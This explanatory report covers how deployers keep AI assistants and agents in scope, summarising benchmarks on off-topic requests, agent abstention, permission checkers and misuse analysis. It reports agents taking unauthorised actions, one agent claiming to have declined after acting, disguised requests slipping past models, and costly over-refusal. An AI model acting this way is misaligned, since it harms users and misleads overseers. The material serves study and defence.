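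Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after their trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate the customer. A filter for unrelated requests would not have blocked the customer's question, because the airline had deployed the chatbot to answer such questions.

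An OpenAI agent acted outside its authority in June 2026 when it breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported that November.

Suppose the hospital group in the X-ray example sets up an assistant for booking scans. The assistant could write a student's history essay, give a patient the wrong time to stop eating before a scan, or cancel someone else's appointment. Restricting its topics would prevent only the essay. Preventing the wrong fasting time requires accurate source material and a check on the answers, and preventing the wrong cancellation requires limits on what the assistant can do.

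### How a deployer narrows a general model

The easiest method is a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used a template that sets out the assistant's role, the requests it should handle and the requests it must refuse. The template also includes rules for resisting attempts to override the instructions, a standard reply to out-of-scope requests, and examples of good answers and refusals.

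The hospital's prompt could allow the assistant to book, move or cancel appointments and to explain how to prepare for a scan. It could forbid the assistant to interpret results, advise on treatment or do anything unrelated to appointments. The ban on medical advice makes sense even when the advice would be right. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to answer questions about a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, a correct answer could still breach regulations or professional norms.

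A system prompt is text that the model processes together with the user's words, and nothing in the software forces the output to comply with it. Its influence can also fade. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, models followed even a single instruction less accurately as the conversation got longer.

A deployer can add a classifier, a separate model that checks each request before the assistant receives it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) explains how to train one without real users' messages. A language model writes many different system prompts, with relevant and irrelevant requests for each. The classifier then learns to label each request as on-topic or off-topic for its system prompt.

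*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate classifier that Uber runs in production. The classifier uses an allowlist of the kinds of request to accept and a blocklist of the kinds to reject. An allowlist alone blocks too many legitimate requests, because nobody can foresee them all. Uber has a language model draft the allowlist from the assistant's code and product requirements. It then runs the classifier silently on real traffic and adds legitimate requests that the draft missed.

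On Uber's own benchmark, this classifier detected 93.5% of out-of-domain interactions, while a generic one based on a language model detected 57.3%. At those rates, about 33 of every 500 out-of-domain requests would get past Uber's classifier and about 214 would get past the generic one. Uber's classifier needs new lists whenever the assistant gains or loses a function. It also checks only the assistant's input and output, so it would miss a harmful action in between that left no trace in the final reply.

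The deployer can also limit the assistant's tools and data. An assistant with no access to scan results cannot disclose them, whatever a user types. This is the strongest control because ordinary software enforces it.

| Control | In the hospital's booking assistant | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Handle appointments only; do not interpret results" | Disguised requests, long conversations, several rules at once |
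| Request classifier | Rejects essays and medical questions before the assistant sees them | Unforeseen requests, changes to the assistant, actions midway through a task |
| Limits on tools and data | No access to scan results | Bad advice that needs no tool, or a permitted tool used on the wrong appointment |

### The OffTopicEval benchmark

Lei and colleagues released OffTopicEval in September 2025 to measure how well models keep to an assigned role. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for medical appointments. They then tested 20 models with downloadable weights in English, Chinese and Hindi, using the following requests:

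- **In-domain requests**, 50 for each assistant in each language, which the assistant should answer. A language model wrote them and three people checked them.
- **Plain out-of-domain requests**, 3,351 in each language. These were factual multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects, which every assistant should refuse.
- **Disguised out-of-domain requests**, made by rewording the plain ones to resemble the assistant's normal work while still asking for the same information.

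The researchers measured the share of in-domain requests each model accepted, A, and the share of out-of-domain requests it refused, R. R is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised requests. The overall score is the harmonic mean of A and R:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Alibaba's Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of in-domain requests. It refused 99.32% of plain out-of-domain requests and 28.70% of disguised ones, so R, the average of those two refusal rates, is 64.01%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77. An ordinary average would give 81.53, but the harmonic mean is lower when the two values differ. A model that refused or answered everything would score zero.

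The English results for some of the models, including closed ones that the researchers tested separately, were:

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Downloadable weights* | | | | |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99% | 80% | 36% | 73 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |
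| *Closed* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |

Lei and colleagues report that three capable open models (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B) failed on average on 12.24% of plain requests and 70.72% of disguised ones. The second figure appears to be a mistake. Their results table shows the models' refusal rate falling by 70.72 percentage points, from 87.76% to 17.04%, so the models wrongly answered about 83% of the disguised requests.

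Qwen-3 235B scored higher in Chinese (82) and Hindi (88) because it refused more of the disguised requests. The researchers had translated these requests from English, which may have weakened the disguise.

Answering one out-of-domain request made the model more likely to answer others. In a test of Llama-3.3 70B as a human resources assistant, the conversation began with a disguised out-of-domain request that the model was known to answer. The model then refused 53.0% of plain out-of-domain requests, down from 99.6%, and 2.8% of disguised ones, down from 68.9%. A deployer could limit this effect by starting a new conversation after the classifier catches an off-topic exchange.

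### Reminder prompts

Lei and colleagues also tried adding two short reminders after the user's message. One told the model to "focus on the system prompt" before responding. The other told it to restate the request in its shortest form and answer that.

The reminder about the system prompt raised Llama-3.3 70B's English score from 54 to 95 and Qwen-3 30B's from 65 to 92. Llama still accepted 98% of in-domain requests with the reminder, but Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37%, down from 74%, and Mistral 24B accepted only 19% in Hindi. GPT-5 gained about three points from either reminder. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained nearly four from restating the request but lost more than eight from the reminder about the system prompt. A deployer therefore has to test a reminder on its own model, in each language its customers use, with both legitimate and off-topic requests.

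### What an OffTopicEval score means for a deployer

The score weights acceptance and refusal equally, which rarely matches a deployer's traffic. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,500 are in domain and 500 are plain out-of-domain requests. At the benchmark's rates, GPT-4o mini would wrongly refuse about 3,350 in-domain requests and answer 12 out-of-domain ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku would wrongly refuse about ten and answer 460. GPT-4o mini has the higher score, but most shops would be better off with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

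Lei and colleagues defend their use of harmless trivia by arguing that a model that answers a forbidden question has lost control, which signals a risk of costly failures like Air Canada's. The claim about lost control is reasonable when the model was explicitly told not to answer. But Air Canada is a poor example because its chatbot gave a wrong answer to a question within its scope, which a perfect score on OffTopicEval would not have prevented.

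The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The closed models' results already showed that a high score was possible. The measurements from 2026 use different tests, so they do not show how much scores on disguised requests have changed.

### Requests that fall under several rules

An off-topic request is fairly easy to judge because the assistant should refuse all of it, but many real requests mix permitted and forbidden parts. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one company rule. The chatbots made errors about three times as often in these cases as in the others.

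For example, a customer with diabetes might ask a food company's chatbot which product to choose for lunch. If the company lets the chatbot describe products but forbids personal medical advice, the chatbot should give the product information and leave out the advice.

The researchers generated rules for 30 fictional companies and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. The five models they tested mishandled between 2.4% and 4.2% of requests involving a single rule, but between 15.9% and 49.3% of the combined ones. If errors on separate rules were independent, a model that failed 4.2% of the time on one rule would fail about 12% of requests involving three. Every model's actual rate was higher, so combining rules adds difficulty beyond that of the individual rules. A failed reply usually either left out permitted information or included something forbidden, but not both.

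For seven of the nine models in the full test, the hardest requests were those that required the chatbot to obtain something, such as proof of identity, before answering. The hospital's assistant would face this problem whenever a patient asked to move an appointment.

The researchers also sent 30 combined requests to each of three chatbots that city governments had deployed, and judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong. They had chosen difficult requests, so the cities' residents probably see a lower error rate. The method is still useful to deployers, because an assistant that passes a separate test for each rule may fail when a customer's question involves two of them.

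### Stopping when a task is unclear

A customer can ignore an assistant's off-topic answer, but an agent acting outside its context of use may delete a file or send money. The agent's instructions can be legitimate and still leave out information it needs before acting.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether agents would stop in such cases. They ran 12 models through 144 simulated scenarios with incomplete instructions and risky tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. Each agent received a standard prompt, one that also allowed it to quit, or one that required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another model rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

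Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 points, while a requirement to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet changed most, quitting 72% of the tasks. Its safety rating rose from 1.01 to 2.22, with almost no loss of helpfulness. But GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

These figures probably understate how much quitting reduces helpfulness. Every scenario contained a hazard, so stopping was often the right choice, and most models started with a helpfulness rating of around 1, which could not fall much further. The study does not show how often the same instruction would interrupt a routine task.

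*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent had everything it needed. The other differed by a single detail that meant the agent should not act, such as a missing instruction or two conflicting records. An agent earned credit for a pair only if it acted in the first task and declined or asked a question in the second. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that chose at random between acting and declining could expect at most 25%.

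The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have stopped. If success on one kind of task were unrelated to success on the other, they would have got about 48% of pairs right on average, and they got 45.7%. Models that were better at completing tasks were therefore little or no better at stopping when they should.

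Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached almost the same paired score, but Gemini completed more of the legitimate tasks (90.5% against 76.5%) and Claude stopped correctly on more of the others (79.0% against 65.4%). Gemini's balance may be better for drafting meeting notes, while a deployer would probably prefer Claude's for making payments.

When the agents should have stopped, their runs ended in four ways:

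| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked, without taking the critical action | 59.9% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Took no critical action but never explained why | 17.8% |
| Took the critical action and then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last outcome is the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. An unexplained halt does less harm, but it leaves the user unaware that anything needs attention. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests customer service agents against manipulative users, likewise does not count an unexplained failure as a refusal.

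Agents were no more likely to hold back when the task would change something than when it only required a report. When the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent, so giving such an agent more information would not help much.

### Permitted tools and the wrong targets

Limits on tools are firm but often too coarse, so an agent allowed to cancel appointments can still cancel the wrong one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with HarnessAudit-Bench, a set of 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. They recorded every tool an agent used, every file or record it opened and every message it sent to other agents. They scored how well it kept to its limits, with 1 meaning no violations.

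In all ten combinations of model and agent software, agents scored lower on using the right records than on using the right tools. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 0.62 for tools and 0.39 for records in one of the two agent programs that ran it. Teams of agents scored 0.63 for records, compared with 0.85 for single agents.

Agents that finished more of the work often crossed more limits. In the same software, Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.74 against 0.56) but kept to its limits less well (0.34 against 0.77). But the researchers withheld the audit rules from the agents, so the agents may have crossed some limits that nobody had explained to them. In *ScopeBench* (2026), where users did state the limits of a security task, models of almost equal capability still differed significantly in how well they respected those limits.

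The software around a model also affects how often an agent goes beyond its task. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding products 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. They counted how often an agent did something the user had not authorised. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. OpenHands did not complete fewer tasks overall, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

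Qu and colleagues also took 76 tasks and removed the explicit statement of what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, this raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 0% to 17.1% with one model, and by 12 and 17 percentage points with two others. In a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, the effect for one of these models was only 2.6 points. The researchers see the statement as a flaw in a test because an agent can follow it without working out the limits for itself, but this is a good reason for deployers to include one.

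### Telling the permission checker what is allowed

Asking a person to approve every action is slow, so some coding products instead use a permission checker, a second model that approves or blocks each proposed action. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The 128 main tasks included cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files.

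The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, and blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions in the same tasks. The researchers found no significant evidence that any of the checkers could distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. It made slightly more of these mistakes in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, wrongful approvals fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever the checker prompted it for a closer look, and Claude Code blocks an action when the verdict is missing. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

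The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask for old files to go without mentioning that colleagues' files should stay. The researchers added one sentence to each request, stating for example which owner's files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions:

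| Product | Unauthorised actions approved, before | After | Authorised actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

*The range for Codex covers two runs.*

Both kinds of error fell, although a stricter filter normally blocks more legitimate work. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the files and services in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

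This is strong evidence for writing limits into requests, but each sentence came from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct. A real user may not know that a shared folder contains colleagues' work. The study also did not test attackers who adapt to the checker. Some errors remained even when the checker recognised the limit. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A product could prevent this with a fixed rule to always block poorly authorised actions or ask the user first.

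### The cost of refusing too much

Most blocks can be wrong when unauthorised actions are rare, as with the detector's alarms on X-rays. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are unauthorised, the checker with Claude Code's improved rates would block about nine of the ten, along with about 20 legitimate actions. About two out of three blocks would be mistakes, and a user who noticed this might start overriding every block.

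In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small model's success rate on customer service tasks fell from 86.5% to 82.2% when a guard checked its tool calls. With 400 runs in each condition, chance could account for that difference. The fall on retail tasks, from 86.9% to 75.0%, is less likely to be due to chance.

Vague instructions to be careful can be worse than none. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 202 spoken commands to a car, with details of the speaker and the car's state. The models should have carried out 41 of them. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, refused all 41 when given general safety guidance. With specific rules for each situation, it refused 17 but wrongly carried out six of the other 161. The strongest models refused at most two of the 41 and wrongly carried out two or three of the 161.

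The researchers gave the models seven possible responses, including asking for clarification, asking for confirmation and leaving the action to the driver. These options matter because a question usually inconveniences the user less than a refusal. If a question takes a minute of the user's time and a wrongly deleted file takes ten hours to replace, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 600. If the user could undo the action in two minutes, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake is more likely than not.

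Some actions are too dangerous to depend on the model's judgement. Afroze and colleagues recommend separate software that checks permissions and the state of the car before any action is taken. Such software could keep the doors locked at motorway speed even if the model approved a request to open them.

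## Anticipating misuse before release

A car can keep its doors locked at motorway speed because engineers anticipated the danger of someone opening them. The provider of the X-ray tool likewise needs to anticipate misuse, because many people in a hospital could find other uses for its urgency score. Some of these uses are easy to predict, but the provider will discover others only by watching staff, asking them or trying to break the rules for using the tool.

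### Kinds of misuse

It helps to sort misuse by what the user knows and wants, because these largely determine how a provider could anticipate it.

| Kind | In the X-ray example | How to look for it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A new member of staff reads "priority 1" as the lowest priority | Watch people use a realistic mock-up | People who slip often do not notice, so they cannot report it |
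| Over-reliance | A radiologist skims images without a flag because the tool has usually been right | Run longer trials with planted misses | Trust builds up over weeks |
| Deliberate use for another purpose | An administrator uses urgency scores to set staffing | Hold interviews and analyse hazards | The person sees nothing wrong and will usually explain the plan |
| Malicious misuse | A clerk searches old X-rays for blackmail material | Write misuse cases and use red teams | The person will hide it |

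Observing people use a system matters most for anticipating honest mistakes. According to FDA's 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, manufacturers cannot anticipate many use errors until they simulate a device's use and observe it.

An ordinary simulation would still fail to detect most over-reliance. If 2% of images are urgent and the tool misses one in ten of those, only about one unflagged image in 440 is urgent. A radiologist who reads 50 unflagged images in a test session has a 90% chance of seeing no urgent ones, in which case the session can't show whether the radiologist has stopped looking carefully. Testers have to add urgent images that the tool failed to flag.

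### How medical and road-vehicle rules divide misuse

The FDA separates use error from abnormal use. In a use error, a user acts, or fails to act, in a way the manufacturer did not expect and gets a result the user did not expect. The result must also be harmful or potentially harmful, and a device fault must not be its only cause. The night doctor's mistake is a use error by this definition.

Abnormal use is intentional and covers reckless use, violations and sabotage that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control through the design of the user interface. The blackmailing clerk may belong here, but the administrator does not fit either definition well. The staff rota turns out as the administrator intended, and planning it from the hospital's own data hardly seems reckless. The FDA's list of hazards could cover this case because it includes uses that a manufacturer "could have anticipated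 but did not consider".

The international usability standard for medical devices defines abnormal use in much the same way. Johner Institute, a consultancy, breaks the definition into three conditions: the user acts consciously, the act violates normal use, and the manufacturer can hardly control the risk. The consultancy finds the third condition puzzling, and applying it to the clerk gives an odd result. If the provider could prevent the clerk's search by making the tool accept only images from the current queue, the search might no longer count as abnormal use, even though the behaviour is the same.

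Labelling a use "abnormal" affects who handles its risks. Under the first edition of IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), a manufacturer can use the usability process to identify abnormal use but not to assess or reduce its risks. The clerk's search therefore needs a separate security process, and a provider with only a usability team may record the problem without addressing it.

Car makers draw a similar distinction. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene in low sun. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

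ISO asks for an analysis of both direct and indirect misuse. Switching on a motorway feature in a town is direct misuse because the act itself creates the danger, while failing to watch the road is indirect misuse because it leaves nobody to catch the system's mistakes. The driver who died at Delray Beach had misused the system in both ways.

The boundary of feature abuse is less clear. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), the standard's withdrawn predecessor, used the term for an intentional alteration of how the system operates, which would cover hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool the hands-on check. The 2022 wording could also cover a driver who knowingly reads a book at 70 mph. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, uses "abuse" to mean use by a driver who could not take over if necessary. Because the definitions differ, a provider could easily dismiss awkward cases as abuse.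 It does better to record the act and decide what to do about it than to argue over its category.

### Guide words applied to the X-ray tool

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for ways in which a process could depart from its design. Ziosi and colleagues describe how analysts apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to the features of a system. For the X-ray tool, a team could proceed as follows:

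1. Write down what should happen: the tool scores each new image, and radiologists read the images with high scores first.
2. List the features of that step that could vary, such as who sees the score, what they use it for and how many images the tool receives.
3. Combine each feature with each guide word and discard the combinations that make no sense.
4. For the rest, record the consequence and any change that would prevent it.
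5. Give every change an owner and a date.

An invented session might produce these entries:

| Guide word and feature | What someone does | Consequence | Change before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other than (purpose) | An administrator sets staffing from weekly flag counts | Too few radiologists when urgent cases rise | Leave flag counts out of management reports and show waiting times instead |
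| As well as (recipients) | Staff send scores to an employer's health service along with the images | The employer treats a high score as a diagnosis | Remove scores from exported files |
| More (images) | Staff resubmit a friend's X-ray until it gets a high score | Other patients wait longer | Keep the first score unless a radiologist asks for a new one |
| Less (reading time) | Radiologists skim images without a flag | They overlook the urgent images the tool missed | Hide the flag while an image is open |
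| No (score) | Staff keep reading from the top after the server fails overnight | Urgent images further down wait unnoticed | Show a warning that the queue is unranked |

Under the administrator's plan, the rota would barely change even if the urgent work doubled, because most of the tool's flags are false. With 2% of 10,000 images urgent, the tool raises 180 correct flags and 980 false ones, or 1,160 in total. If the number of urgent images doubles to 400, it raises 360 correct flags and 960 false ones, or 1,320 in total, which is only 14% more.

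In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. They would find the server failure quickly but could easily miss the case of the administrator, because every component works in that case.

### Tracing decisions through the hospital

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, suits problems in which nothing breaks. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from the idea that accidents often result from inadequate control, including decisions that people make with the wrong information. It has four steps, shown here with the administrator's plan:

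1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is harm to a patient from late treatment. The hazard is an urgent image that stays unread for more than three days.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The administrator sets the rota, radiologists read images, and the tool orders the queue. The drawing also shows the information that comes back to each of them.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each decision, the team asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to make it, to make it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon. Cutting a shift is dangerous when unread images are already piling up.
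4. **Explain how each could happen.** The administrator might cut the shift because the weekly report shows the number of flags but not the number of unread images.

Applying the guide words showed that the administrator might misuse the scores. STPA also shows why: an administrator who receives no figures about unread images will look for a substitute, even if the instructions forbid it. Supplying those figures is therefore a better remedy than prohibiting the misuse. STPA requires an accurate diagram of how the hospital works, which takes time to draw. Anyone missing from the diagram, such as a clerk with no official part in reading X-rays, is likely to be missed in the analysis too.

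### Starting from what someone wants

Misuse cases are a better way to find the clerk. Software researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed them in 2000 as a counterpart to use cases, which describe how a legitimate user reaches a goal. A team writing a misuse case takes the perspective of someone the system's owner would want to stop. It lists what the system holds that someone might want, names a person who wants it, and writes out that person's steps until the plan succeeds or runs into an obstacle.

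For the X-ray tool, the team might write:

- **Actor and aim:** a records clerk wants evidence that a local politician is ill.
- **Means:** the clerk's ordinary login opens the image archive.
- **Steps:** the clerk finds the politician's old X-rays, submits them to the tool and notes any high scores.
- **Obstacles today:** none, if the tool accepts old images from any account.
- **New requirements:** the tool accepts only images from the current queue, hides scores from non-clinical accounts and records every request.

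The actor's aim need not be malicious. A team that wrote a case for "an administrator who must cut overtime by 10%" would probably identify the staffing misuse within minutes. The method's weakness is that the team has to think of the actor, and engineers may find it easier to imagine a hacker than a colleague trying to stay within a budget.

### Trying it for real

A misuse case is only a story until somebody attempts it. A red team makes the attempt on a real system. U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidance from NIST, sets out how to run such an exercise for general-purpose models. The developer should:

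- give the team a definite goal, a measure of success and a reason to succeed
- choose people with relevant expertise who are independent of the developer
- give them at least as much information as an attacker would have
- compare their time, skill and money with those of a real attacker, and make the task easier if the team has less
- test the model with and without its safeguards, and inside the product that people will use.

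The hospital group could apply the same advice on a small scale by placing a fictitious politician's records in the archive, then giving two technicians a clerk's login and a day to obtain the politician's score.

An exercise with a fixed goal tests whether a known misuse is possible, but may never reveal an unknown one. To find unknown misuses, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests giving experts access to partly trained versions of a model and letting them experiment freely. A developer needs both kinds of exercise, and should not treat a list of blocked attacks as evidence that it has found all the attacks.

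A red team's failure to get past a safeguard is weak evidence that the system is safe. Suppose one attempt in 500 gets past the safeguard. A team that makes 200 independent attempts has a 67% chance of never succeeding, but if the public makes 100,000 attempts, about 200 will work. Some attempts are too dangerous or unethical to carry out, such as making a weapon or producing intimate images of real people, so testers have to use substitutes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises that a substitute be at least as easy as the real harm, so that failing at the substitute suggests testers would fail at the real harm too.

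### Asking the people affected

The methods so far depend on what the team already knows about the hospital. Nurses, porters, night doctors and patients know things the team doesn't, and a short interview with an administrator might have revealed the staffing plan without any analysis. The most useful questions are about people's work rather than the software. For example, asking "What do you do when you are two people short?" is more likely to uncover a misuse than asking "How might someone misuse this tool?"

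Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built this kind of consultation into a third-party assessment. They wrote separate interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. They tried the method on two real systems: a tool that labels business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They also interviewed six experts about the method. They found early signs that it identifies problems specific to a system, but two cases cannot show how many problems it misses.

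Consultation also depends on who feels free to speak. With a manager in the room, a junior radiographer may not want to tell the provider that colleagues already ignore the rules. People who plan to use the system for blackmail will not disclose it.

### Whether aids help people foresee harm

Kim and colleagues note that most approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable or effective. This gap is serious for these methods of anticipating misuse because they all rely on human imagination. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination, and urged the government to make exercising imagination routine.

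AI researchers took up the phrase in 2020, when the machine learning conference NeurIPS began asking authors to state the wider effects of their work. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Margarita Boyarskaya, Alexandra Olteanu and Kate Crawford argued that authors needed help to consider the context of a system and everyone it might affect. Others used games and fiction, as in the Black Mirror Writers Room, an exercise named after a television series about technology going wrong.

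Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether stories help people anticipate harms. They had a language model turn each of 38 ideas for consumer health products into situations with a user, a patient, a benefit, a harm and a way the product could fail. The model then acted out the situations and condensed them into stories of about five sentences. In one, an AI system rates a construction worker as at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps. He explains that his job is physically demanding, but the doctor trusts the score and orders unnecessary tests.

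The researchers randomly assigned 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to three groups of 15. Everyone was asked to fill in part of a model card by describing at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system. They all began with a tutorial of about 15 minutes that included examples of benefits and harms. One group then started on the model card immediately. Another first read one good and one bad story about a product. The third first explored such stories in a discussion with experts simulated by a language model. The researchers then sorted the harms people described into 17 types.

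| | No stories | Stories to read | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms described | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm covered | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share concerning well-being, loss of service or privacy | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the types. If p is the share of answers in each type, it is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same spread. By that measure, the group without stories used about 5 types, the readers about 8 and the discussion group 13.

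After reading the stories, people listed different harms, such as financial loss and demeaning treatment of a social group, but not many more in total. Privacy came up less often, falling from 14 mentions to 8 in the discussion group. A provider that wants both the common harms and the unusual ones could ask people to list harms before they read any stories and again afterwards.

The result is encouraging but tentative. Seven types of harm appeared only in the discussion group, and three of those rest on a single answer. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The discussion group also spent longer on the session, and no group held a discussion without stories, so the discussion may have mattered more than the stories.

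Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but their test statistics run as high as 686, which is implausible for 45 people. Most likely, the test counted computer-generated resamples of the data as extra participants. A simulated survey in which a language model answered as 150 invented people showed the same pattern, but that is evidence only about the model's answers.

Breadth is also an imperfect measure of foresight. One participant in the storytelling group mentioned deepfake pornography, which has little to do with most health monitors. Nobody checked whether the harms later occurred, or whether a developer would have changed a product because of them. The study supports using stories to start a session, especially with people who say they cannot think of any risks, but it does not justify skipping the hazard analysis.

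### From capability to actor to harm

The X-ray tool does one thing, so a team anticipating its misuse can start from the hospital setting. A general-purpose model has no single setting, so its developer usually starts from what the model can do.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), written at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's risk framework for developers of these systems. It asks a developer to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses beyond any intended purpose, such as disinformation or help with weapons. The developer then considers the effects on individuals, groups and society, partly through questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether someone could use the system for surveillance.

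The U.S. AI Safety Institute puts the actor between the capability and the harm. Its draft covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, and proposes this sequence:

1. Before training, forecast the new model's capabilities from similar models already in use.
2. For each worrying capability, write a threat profile that names the actor, the chain of tasks leading to harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself.
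3. Estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
4. Compare this with what the actor could already do with existing tools.

One capability can need several profiles. A criminal gang and a foreign government would both like a model that finds flaws in software, but they would use it differently.

Writing out the chain of tasks prevents the common mistake of treating an impressive capability as a danger in itself. For example, a fraud might need a list of targets, a convincing message and a bank account that can receive the money. If a small gang's chances of managing these are 80%, 50% and 5%, the whole plan works 2% of the time. A model that made every message convincing would raise this to 4%, while help that raised the chance of getting a bank account to 50% would raise it to 20%, even though writing may look like the more impressive skill.

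### Ranking the candidates

A developer cannot work on every profile at once. The invented figures below rank three misuses by the harm a new model would add, expressed in money for simplicity.

| Misuse | Expected cases a year without the model | With the model | Harm per case | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | 1,000 | 1,300 | $2,000 | $600,000 |
| Ransomware attack on a hospital | 0.01 | 0.02 | $50 million | $500,000 |
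| Poisoning with a recipe found in any library | 0.001 | 0.001 | $100 million | $0 |

The poisoning is the most severe misuse but ranks last, because the model adds nothing to what a library offers. Fraud ranks first by a small margin.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to consider magnitude as well as likelihood when ranking misuses, particularly when the damage would be irreversible or catastrophic. Their warning signs of a large impact include bias that affects many people in the same way, simultaneous failures in several critical services, and misuse for weapons. The likely impact increases with the number of these factors present, although the profile has no scoring system for them. On this view, the ransomware attack might deserve attention before the fraud, because patients could die if a hospital cannot treat them, and that harm is irreversible.

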